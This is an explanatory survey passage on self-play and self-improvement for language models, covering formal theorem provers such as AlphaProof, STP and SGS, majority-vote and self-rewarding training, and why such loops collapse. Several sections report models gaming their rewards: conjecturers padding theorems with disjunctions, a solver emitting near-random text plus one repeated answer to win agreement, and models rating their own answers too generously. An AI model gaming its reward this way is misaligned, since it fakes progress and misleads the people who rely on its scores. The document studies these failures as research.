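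A failed proof attempt is less informative, because the statement may be false or just hard to prove. To show that a statement is false, the system has to prove its negation, and Lean can check that proof in the same way.

A game of Go always starts from an empty board, but a theorem prover needs a supply of good statements to prove. A program could produce true statements forever by adding pairs of numbers, and Lean would accept a proof that 212 + 345 = 557 just as it would accept a proof of a famous theorem. Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving or whether it expresses the intended problem. The main systems differ mostly in how they get good statements.

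### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got its statements by translating problems that people had written. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the system.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these translations to train a Gemini language model to do the same. To produce more training examples, the model translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. Whenever it succeeded, the team added the new translation to the training data.

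The translation model eventually turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong. When Lean experts checked its translations of 50 olympiad problems, 60% were right. But a wrong translation can still be useful. If it leaves out a condition such as "n is positive", a true statement may become false, and AlphaProof can practise by disproving it.

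AlphaProof starts with a pretrained network of three billion parameters. The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Given the current facts and goals, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

AlphaProof's search scores tactics much as AlphaZero scores moves. Because a tactic can be almost any piece of text, the search samples six suggestions at a time and draws more at points it visits often. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move, and it explores a single search tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

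In AlphaProof's main training stage, half of the attempts aim to prove a statement and half to disprove it. The network trains only on successful attempts, using the tactics in the proof and the number of steps that remained at each point. Hubert and colleagues also adjust the mix of problems as AlphaProof improves. A statement it solves only some of the time gets ten times the weight of one it keeps failing, and a thousand times the weight of one it proves reliably. Each search starts with a budget of 250 simulations, which rises by 17% for every recent failure on that statement, up to 16,000.

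This stage is expert iteration on problems originally written by people. It took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, it uses a method closer to self-play. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original, using the same loop as before, until it proves the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. The system supplies its own tasks, but the Gemini model doesn't learn to write better ones.

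The table shows results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a high-school competition, and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The IMO set leaves out geometry.

| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
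| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest test-time training used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search in the table, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the variants. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in computation added about 4 percentage points within search, and about 5 between the longest search and the longest test-time training. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

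Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's IMO. DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, to solve the geometry problem because Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed to state such problems. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

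Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model suggested 500 possible answers to each. AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong answers for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the third. That problem was the hardest in the competition, and only five contestants solved it. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than contestants have.

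Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that other systems have since reached gold-medal level. Hubert and colleagues caution that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research also requires new ones. AI has since solved famous open problems. The results alone don't show how developers trained the systems, so they aren't evidence for or against self-play having played a role.

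### Starting from axioms: Minimo

Minimo, a 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, uses no human problems or proofs. It starts with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of a subject, the basic assumptions from which its theorems follow. The same model writes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

A network with random weights would normally write gibberish, so Minimo restricts it to symbols that keep the statement well formed. Every conjecture is therefore meaningful, though it may be false. Training rewards conjectures that are provable but hard for the current prover, so the rewarded conjectures get harder as the prover improves.

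Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search for one theorem may prove several smaller facts along the way, and Minimo relabels these as if they had been the goal. This gives a weak prover many more successes to train on.

Minimo improved from the axioms alone in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, producing true conjectures that were harder for it to prove. These settings were small and simplified. Dong and Ma (2025) write in *STP* that Minimo's prover chose from a finite set of possible steps and that training lasted only five rounds. Chen and Li add that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

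### Conjecturing in Lean: STP

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) brings conjecturing to Lean, starting from a pretrained model. In expert iteration on a fixed set of statements, nearly all attempts fail once the model has proved the easier ones, and they wanted to overcome this. At one point in their experiments, a model had proved about 11% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of statements without proofs. Of its next 2.5 million attempts at the rest, only 131 succeeded.

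In STP, one model acts as both conjecturer and prover. Each round has four steps:

1. The conjecturer reads a theorem that the model has already proved, its proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It then writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes many attempts at the new conjectures and at the unproved statements from the collection, dividing its effort about equally between them.
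3. Lean checks the attempts, and the prover trains on the correct proofs.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1, and the conjecture must pass filters designed to remove inelegant statements.

The lemma rule helps keep the conjecturer close to the theorem it started with. The prover correctly proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more to learn from than in expert iteration.

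After about 241 million attempted proofs and 3.6 million conjectures, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. Dong and Ma compare this with about 13% for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration, but that system came from a different project, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of self-play alone. In a fairer test, which used another proof checker called Isabelle, each method started from the same versions of the model, saved at several points in STP training. STP improved faster than expert iteration or repeated attempts without further training.

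STP writes each proof in one go, without a tree search. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a test based on high-school competitions, but only 8 of 644 Putnam problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points to two weaknesses in the loop: the conjectures drift towards a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and the constantly changing training data makes learning unstable.

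### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Dong and Ma, argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that such loops level off because the conjecturer learns to exploit its reward. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide that scores the quality of each conjecture. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter theorem prover.

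The goal was to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. The researchers had already removed easy problems and those they found to be false or badly translated. In each round, the conjecturer reads every unsolved problem and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at each original problem and each new theorem. It then trains on correct proofs, but only for problems it solves at most half the time.

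The guide rates how relevant a new theorem is to its target problem, from 0 to 5. It adds up to 2 points for a simple conclusion and 1 if there are no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is highly complex, the whole score is 0. Before the system rescales the rewards in each round, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × guide score

where s is the solve rate. The reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. Suppose that the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and that the guide gives 4 points for relevance and full marks for simplicity and assumptions. The reward is 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A convoluted theorem with the same solve rate earns nothing.

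The "self-guided" system needed some outside guidance. The researchers read conjectures from a long trial run and wrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They also had to train the guide on 2,048 examples from a different model, because at first its scores were in the right format only about half the time.

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems that each had solved after C attempts:

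R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the limit the curve approaches, M is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly it rises. The limit for SGS was 7% higher than for the best version of reinforcement learning without self-play. SGS passed that method's projected limit in fewer than 80 rounds. The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts, and SGS solved nearly 10% of those in 8 million.

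After about 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per problem. This doesn't make the small model a better prover in general. It had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt had worked. The larger model didn't train on these problems. The result is still useful to anyone who wants proofs of particular theorems, because a correct proof is valuable however many attempts it took.

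### What happened when parts were removed

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions of SGS with one or more parts missing or changed:

| Version | Problems solved | Practice theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Projected limit of 67.1% | Stayed close to the target problems in length and form |
| No guide | Projected limit of 65.5% | Over 80% had "either-or" conclusions |
| Conjecturer never trained | Better than no self-play, worse than no guide | The solver soon mastered them |
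| No guide, and conjecturer never saw the target problems | No better than no self-play | Many were suitably hard but didn't help |
| Solver trained with CISPO | No better than CISPO alone | Nearly all were too easy or too hard |

Without the guide, the conjecturer produced more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver made less progress on the target problems. Most of the new theorems were disjunctions (statements of the form "A or B or C"), compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A disjunction is true if any one of its parts is true, so the conjecturer can make an easy fact harder to prove by joining it to false or irrelevant statements. The solver then practises finding the right part, which may teach it little mathematics.

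The guide was told to penalise complicated disjunctions, so their rarity in the full system mainly shows that it followed instructions. The projected limits with and without the guide differ by only 1.6 percentage points, while repeated fits to random halves of the data varied by about 1.1 points. However, the full system was ahead of the version without a guide throughout training, which is better evidence that the guide helped.

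Showing the conjecturer the unsolved target problems mattered more than using the guide. Self-play brought no benefit when both were removed, but restoring the target problems alone recovered most of the gain. Difficulty alone was therefore a poor measure of how useful a practice theorem was, as Sundaram and colleagues also found in experiments with hard mathematics problems.

When the researchers left the conjecturer untrained, as in AlphaProof, it couldn't exploit its reward, but it kept writing the same kinds of theorem. As the solver mastered them, fewer useful ones remained, until it had little left to train on except the original problems, as it would without self-play.

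The last row of the table concerns the solver. CISPO is a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. It quickly made the solver's proofs less varied. If a solver writes almost the same proof every time, its eight attempts usually all succeed or all fail. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it can't learn which theorems to write. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of harder problems, but they suggest that CISPO could also work with an added incentive for variety.

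### When should conjecturing keep working?

Chen and Li study the loop mathematically. They treat all possible theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover in the class under study has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer starts from the theorems in the current training set and takes random steps along the links. The prover then trains on the theorems the conjecturer reaches.

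Their main result needs several assumptions. A prover that trains on a sample of theorems must also succeed on most others drawn from the same source, and the conjecturer must be able to list any theorem's neighbours efficiently. The network must also be infinite and well connected. For simple random steps, this means there is a constant κ such that every finite set of theorems satisfies

κ × (links leaving the set) ≥ total number of links at each theorem in the set, added up

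Under these assumptions, the number of theorems that the prover can reliably prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Two simple networks show why the connections matter. In the first, the theorems form an endless line, each linked to the one before and the one after. A stretch of n theorems has only two links leaving it, while the total on the right is 2n, so no fixed κ works for every n. In the second, the theorems form an endless tree, each linked to three others. A connected set of n theorems has n + 2 links leaving it and a total of 3n, so κ = 3 is enough. A prover that starts with one theorem and learns all the neighbours of its known theorems in each round will know 21 theorems on the line after ten rounds, and 3,070 on the tree.

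Exponential growth doesn't guarantee interesting mathematics, because the new theorems could all be longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity, which counts the theorems within a chosen number of steps of any theorem the prover can already prove. If two provers can prove the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are clustered together will have fewer new ones within reach. Chen and Li also give a method for choosing neighbouring theorems that spread out the training set. It compares theorems using a model that learns to represent each one as a list of numbers.

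The theory assumes good connections between theorems but doesn't show that real mathematics has them. Its conjecturer can also find theorems that are about equally hard for every prover in the class. STP and SGS have no list of neighbouring theorems, so they use a language model to guess a related theorem and estimate its difficulty from one solver's attempts.

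## Can a model improve itself when nothing outside it checks the answers?

Lean can check any formal proof, but no program can check whether a letter is persuasive or a plan is sensible. A model can still improve at such tasks if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Sudoku shows why this is plausible, since checking a completed grid for repeated numbers takes far less work than solving the puzzle.

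*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this advantage the generation–verification gap and defines it as the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after judging its own attempts, minus the accuracy of all its attempts.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts. When it judges those attempts, it approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones. An approved answer picked at random is therefore right 57% of the time, and the gap between this and the original 40% is 17 percentage points. If the model approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

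Training the model on the answers it approves teaches it to give such answers directly. This is expert iteration with the model's own judgement in place of search. Each round gains at least the gap in accuracy between the approved answers and the model's usual ones, minus whatever accuracy is lost in distillation.

### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one version, the model explained its judgement and scored the answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

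They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. In the example above, the model gains 17 of a possible 60 points, or 29%. The results for Alibaba's Qwen2 models were:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
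| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Larger models gained a larger share of the improvement still available to them. Song and colleagues describe this share, the relative gap, as rising steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, but the trend isn't perfectly smooth. In the older Qwen1.5 family, it was 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When one model answered and a different one judged, larger judges caught more mistakes, but mistakes made by larger answering models were harder to catch.

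On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size, even though the largest Qwen2 model answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the correct answer either.

On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers raised this by 17 points. The three smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but checking still takes some reasoning skill, which the smaller models apparently lacked.

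The gap also shrinks as the model repeats the loop. When Song and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Once a model mostly writes answers that it would approve, filtering them changes little. Some of the early improvement came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

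### Sharpening

Training a model on its own answers can't give it information it didn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that this training instead makes existing knowledge easier to use. In this process, which the paper calls sharpening, training moves probability towards the responses that the model itself rates highest.

For example, a model might give the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. Most attempts fail, but the right answer is the most common one. If the model makes 50 attempts, picks its most common answer and trains on it, it learns to give that answer on the first attempt. If it instead gave one wrong answer 40% of the time, the same training would teach it to give that wrong answer every time.

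In one mathematical analysis, the model's rating of a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole response. This is easy to calculate for any one response, but finding the response with the highest rating can be very hard. Suppose a model starts with the word A with 60% probability and B with 40%. After A, it chooses equally among ten continuations, while after B it always continues in the same way. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, produces a response with a probability of 6%, even though the response that starts with B has a probability of 40%.

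To test sharpening, the researchers sampled 50 responses per question and trained models on the most likely one. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose pairs of models and tasks that had looked promising and reported results from the best version saved during training.

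In the theory, self-improvement is also limited by how often the original model produces its highest-rated response. A modest sample will probably include that response if the model produces it once in 20 attempts, but almost certainly won't if the model produces it once in a million. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the highest-rated response. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Under extra assumptions about the model, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this growth. But it still trains the model towards the same response, so it can't help if that response is wrong.

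A poor rating can also make answers worse. On GSM8K, choosing the most likely of many responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct favoured short ones that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy fell.

### Judging one's own answers, or imitating people's

Methods that work without a verifier differ in what they reward and in how much they still take from people:

| Method | What training favours | What people supply |
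|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Answers to which the model gives high scores | A few thousand examples at the start |
| SPIN | Human answers over the model's own | Human answers throughout |
| TTRL | Answers that agree with the majority | Questions without answers |
| G-Zero | Answers written with a hint over answers written without one | General instructions for writing requests and hints |

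In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written conversations and examples of graded answers. In each later round, a separate, fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote the requests. The model in training answered each request four times and scored its own answers out of 5. It then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to an earlier copy of the model.

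"Self-Rewarding Language Models" trained a model for two rounds using the scores it gave its own answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers to everyday requests. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the higher win rate probably overstates the improvement. Models can also score their own answers too generously. In experiments by Song and colleagues, every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

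SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is a 2024 method by Chen, Deng and colleagues. It uses a formula much like DPO's, but the preferred answer always comes from a human-written dataset and the rejected one from the model's previous version. That previous version is better each round, so the model has to find subtler differences between its own writing and people's. Over four rounds, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with about half of the gain in the first round. Once the model's answers match the human ones, it has nothing left to learn, so SPIN can't take it beyond its dataset.

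### Rewarding agreement

Majority voting, which R-Zero uses to label its self-made questions, needs no human answers. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. TTRL (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this method to train a model on a test's questions before the model is tested on them. AlphaProof's developers use the same name for their method, but AlphaProof uses Lean to check its work. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

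This training is another example of sharpening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealised version of it, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters trained on the same AIME problems. Its answers came to agree with one another much faster than when it trained on the true answers, but its accuracy didn't improve to match.

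Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed majority-vote training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets, with 32 attempts at each problem, and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, was the hardest and has about 17,400 problems. There, it reached roughly 75% of the final score of the model trained on the true answers.

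When the model trained on DAPO problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward because all 32 attempts at a problem agree. The model also collapsed on the easier MATH problems when training went through them more than twice.

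Accuracy did not collapse when the model trained on the AIME problems alone. With only 30 problems, the model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem. All its attempts then earned the same reward, so it had no differences in reward to learn from. On a large collection, the model keeps encountering new problems, and any habit that makes its answers agree more often continues to earn reward.

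Shafayat and colleagues found that voting among the trained model's answers gave only a limited gain over voting among the original model's answers. This suggests that much of the training's improvement to single attempts was already available by voting among the original model's answers.

They tried three ways to avoid collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked. This requires some outside checking.
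- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those answers throughout. This was much more stable and worked about as well, so updating the labels brought little benefit.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed most often delayed the collapse. Over three passes through these problems, the model reached about the same accuracy as one that trained on the true answers to all of DAPO.

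The third remedy needs no answer key, but it leaves out the problems on which the model has most to learn.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, and the method works much less well elsewhere. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting on several Qwen and Llama models. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model made lasting gains. A general Qwen model improved at science questions but collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own predictions led to collapse in every case.

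A small Llama model could benefit from voting after the researchers trained it on 43,500 solutions that included the reasoning. It gained more if they first continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The benefit of voting therefore depended heavily on what the model had already learned from people's work.

Some newer methods make the majority vote harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rephrases each question and rewards answers that agree across versions. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority answers stayed stable with this method but fell sharply under ordinary voting. Another method, TTRL-Guard, tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. If a model makes the same mistake on every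 version of a question, comparing the versions won't reveal it.

### Learning from hints

Voting only works when answers are short enough to match exactly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, wanted a reward that also works for advice, explanations and stories. A proposer writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the generator, answers the request without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint:

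δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

If δ is 0.05, the hint lowers the probability of a typical token by about 5%. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. The reward should be small if the request is easy, because the generator doesn't need the hint, or if the hint adds nothing.

The generator then answers each request again with the hint. It trains with DPO to prefer this answer to the original one, but without seeing the hint, so it learns to write such answers on its own. Training uses only pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because a very large shift may mean the hint gave the answer away or the new answer is too unlike the generator's usual writing.

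A high δ shows that a hint changed the generator's predictions, but not that it improved the answer. A confident but false hint could also produce a high δ. In SPADE, which also uses hints, a program checks whether the hint helped the solver succeed. G-Zero has no such check, and its theoretical guarantee assumes that hints usually improve the answers.

G-Zero's gains were small. After two rounds, the average across seven scores for conversation, instruction following and mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both averages, although it did better than G-Zero on Qwen's mathematics scores. The proposer's reward may matter less than the design suggests. After one round of training on only the half of the pairs with the highest δ, Qwen averaged 34.0, about the same as with no training.

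### Training the judge as well

If a fixed judge limits the solver, improving the judge might raise that limit. DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Experts graded a set of proofs, and a verifier model learned to find faults and predict the grades. A second check, also based on expert judgements, tested whether the faults were real, since the verifier could otherwise predict a low grade correctly but invent the faults.

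The proof-writing model earned rewards for proofs that the verifier rated highly and for assessing its own work accurately. As its proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the combined result as a new training label. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced the experts' grades entirely. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. People still supplied the problems and the grades that started the process.

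*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves judges without changing any model's weights. Its agents are programs that call a fixed language model, and a search repeatedly edits their code and keeps the versions that do well. The search runs in stages. During each stage, one fixed judge scores all the solvers while new judges compete on a separate set of examples with known results. At the end of the stage, the judge that did best on those examples takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old judge.

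The known results keep the judges from drifting. If each judge's measured accuracy is within 2 percentage points of its true accuracy on these examples, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the judge it replaces. They also mean that the system relies on outside data throughout:

| Task | Outside data used to choose the judge |
|---|---|
| Programming | Code changes that had been accepted or rejected |
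| Writing proofs | Human grades for olympiad proofs |
| Writing scientific papers | Past decisions to accept or reject papers |

For programming, the solver also had the benchmark's own tests, so the judge supplemented a verifier rather than replacing it. The best program, using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without an evolving judge.

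The results are less clear where no such tests exist. In proof writing, the best program averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people, but one of the three graders came from the same search that produced the program. Without that grader, the program averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers written by the new system, compared with 21.8% of those from a search that used a fixed judge and a similar amount of computation. The new system also produced one of the reviewers, but the other three accepted more of its papers too, averaging 42% compared with 26%.

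A reviewer from the fixed-judge search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the past decisions on human papers. But the reward treated every acceptance of those AI-written papers as a mistake, and no human reviewer had read them to judge whether any deserved acceptance.

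## Why do language-model self-play loops stop improving or collapse?

R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions for another, improved at mathematics in all three rounds that its developers reported. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) extended R-Zero to five rounds. With the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, close to its starting score. An eight-billion-parameter model's average fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

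Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained the smaller model for 15 rounds with each of six methods. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose and then fell every time:

| Method | Best accuracy | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% | 9 | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% | 7 | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
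| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% | 8 | 45.5% |

The paper's opening analysis calls the bare loop R-Zero, but its appendix describes a simpler loop the team built for comparison. R-Zero peaked in round 3 in one study and round 9 in the other, possibly because a round isn't a standard amount of training.

The bare loop declined the most, even though it checked its answers against the correct ones while R-Zero relied on majority votes. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only cause of decline. These studies used small models, mostly with three to eight billion parameters, so they don't show when larger models would decline.

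### Old questions in new words

R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within the current batch, and it measures similarity by shared wording. Li and colleagues found that the proposer can therefore repeat questions from earlier rounds, or change a question's story while keeping the mathematics. For example, one question might ask how many of 10 chickens and rabbits are rabbits if they have 28 legs in total, and another how many of 10 cars and motorcycles are cars if they have 28 wheels in total. Both are solved by the same method, and both answers are 4.

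GPT-4o checked for repetition by comparing new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of new questions it judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's training, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell.

R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program that solves it, and compares the programs instead of the wording. It penalises questions that are similar to others from the current round or any earlier one. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to reduce forgetting. After five rounds, the smaller model reached 52.6 and the larger one 56.5, and the share of repeated questions had fallen from 59% to 53%.

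The smaller model scored 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions, and 50.5 with the memory but without the comparison of programs. Either change alone therefore avoided most of R-Zero's fall. But R-Diverse also declined in the 15-round runs, so more varied questions seem to delay the decline rather than prevent it.

### Which tasks get into training

Repeated tasks waste practice, but faulty ones can make a model worse. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse* by varying the rewards separately from the data gate, the filter that controls which self-made tasks enter training.

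In a loop similar to Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns to predict what its own Python programs print. A gate restricts training to tasks whose programs run successfully and give the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters training.

The solver received either a verifiable reward for the true output or a self-consistency reward, which is the share of its 16 answers that match the one being scored. If 12 answers are 7 and 4 are 9, each 7 gets 0.75 and each 9 gets 0.25, regardless of what the program prints. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's solve rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

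They tested seven of the eight combinations, both in Python and in a small language designed for the experiment:

| Gate | Output used for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
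| Off | Claimed | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

Every Python run learned with the gate on, even when the solver's reward ignored the true output, while every run with the gate off ended far below the untrained model. The gated runs also improved at finding inputs and writing code, and the ungated runs collapsed on those tests too.

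Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers, as in majority-vote training. Within about 200 steps, its average reward exceeded its true accuracy by nearly 1, the largest gap possible. Pu and colleagues found that faulty tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on them, so such training doesn't filter them out through low rewards.

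A solver rewarded for predicting programs' actual outputs failed for a different reason. Its training data filled up with programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it starts, so the solver can trace the program correctly and still get no reward.

The small language rules out ambiguous programs because any expression that runs has exactly one answer. It has 15 operations on integers, and a typical expression is ADD(MUL(x, 2), y), which gives 10 when x is 3 and y is 4. The language already excludes much of what the gate would filter out, so solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so they can fail even without ambiguous programs. The gains with the gate on are less certain, because they were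 only 7 to 10 points and each score on the 150-problem test has a standard error of about 4 points.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability, whatever the reward. But the gate itself relies on a verifier, since Python has to run every task. Valid tasks aren't always enough for stability, either. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed on human-written competition problems with definite answers. Rewarding agreement may be safer when the task is to predict the output of short programs, where the most common answer is more likely to be right.

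### Loosening the gate

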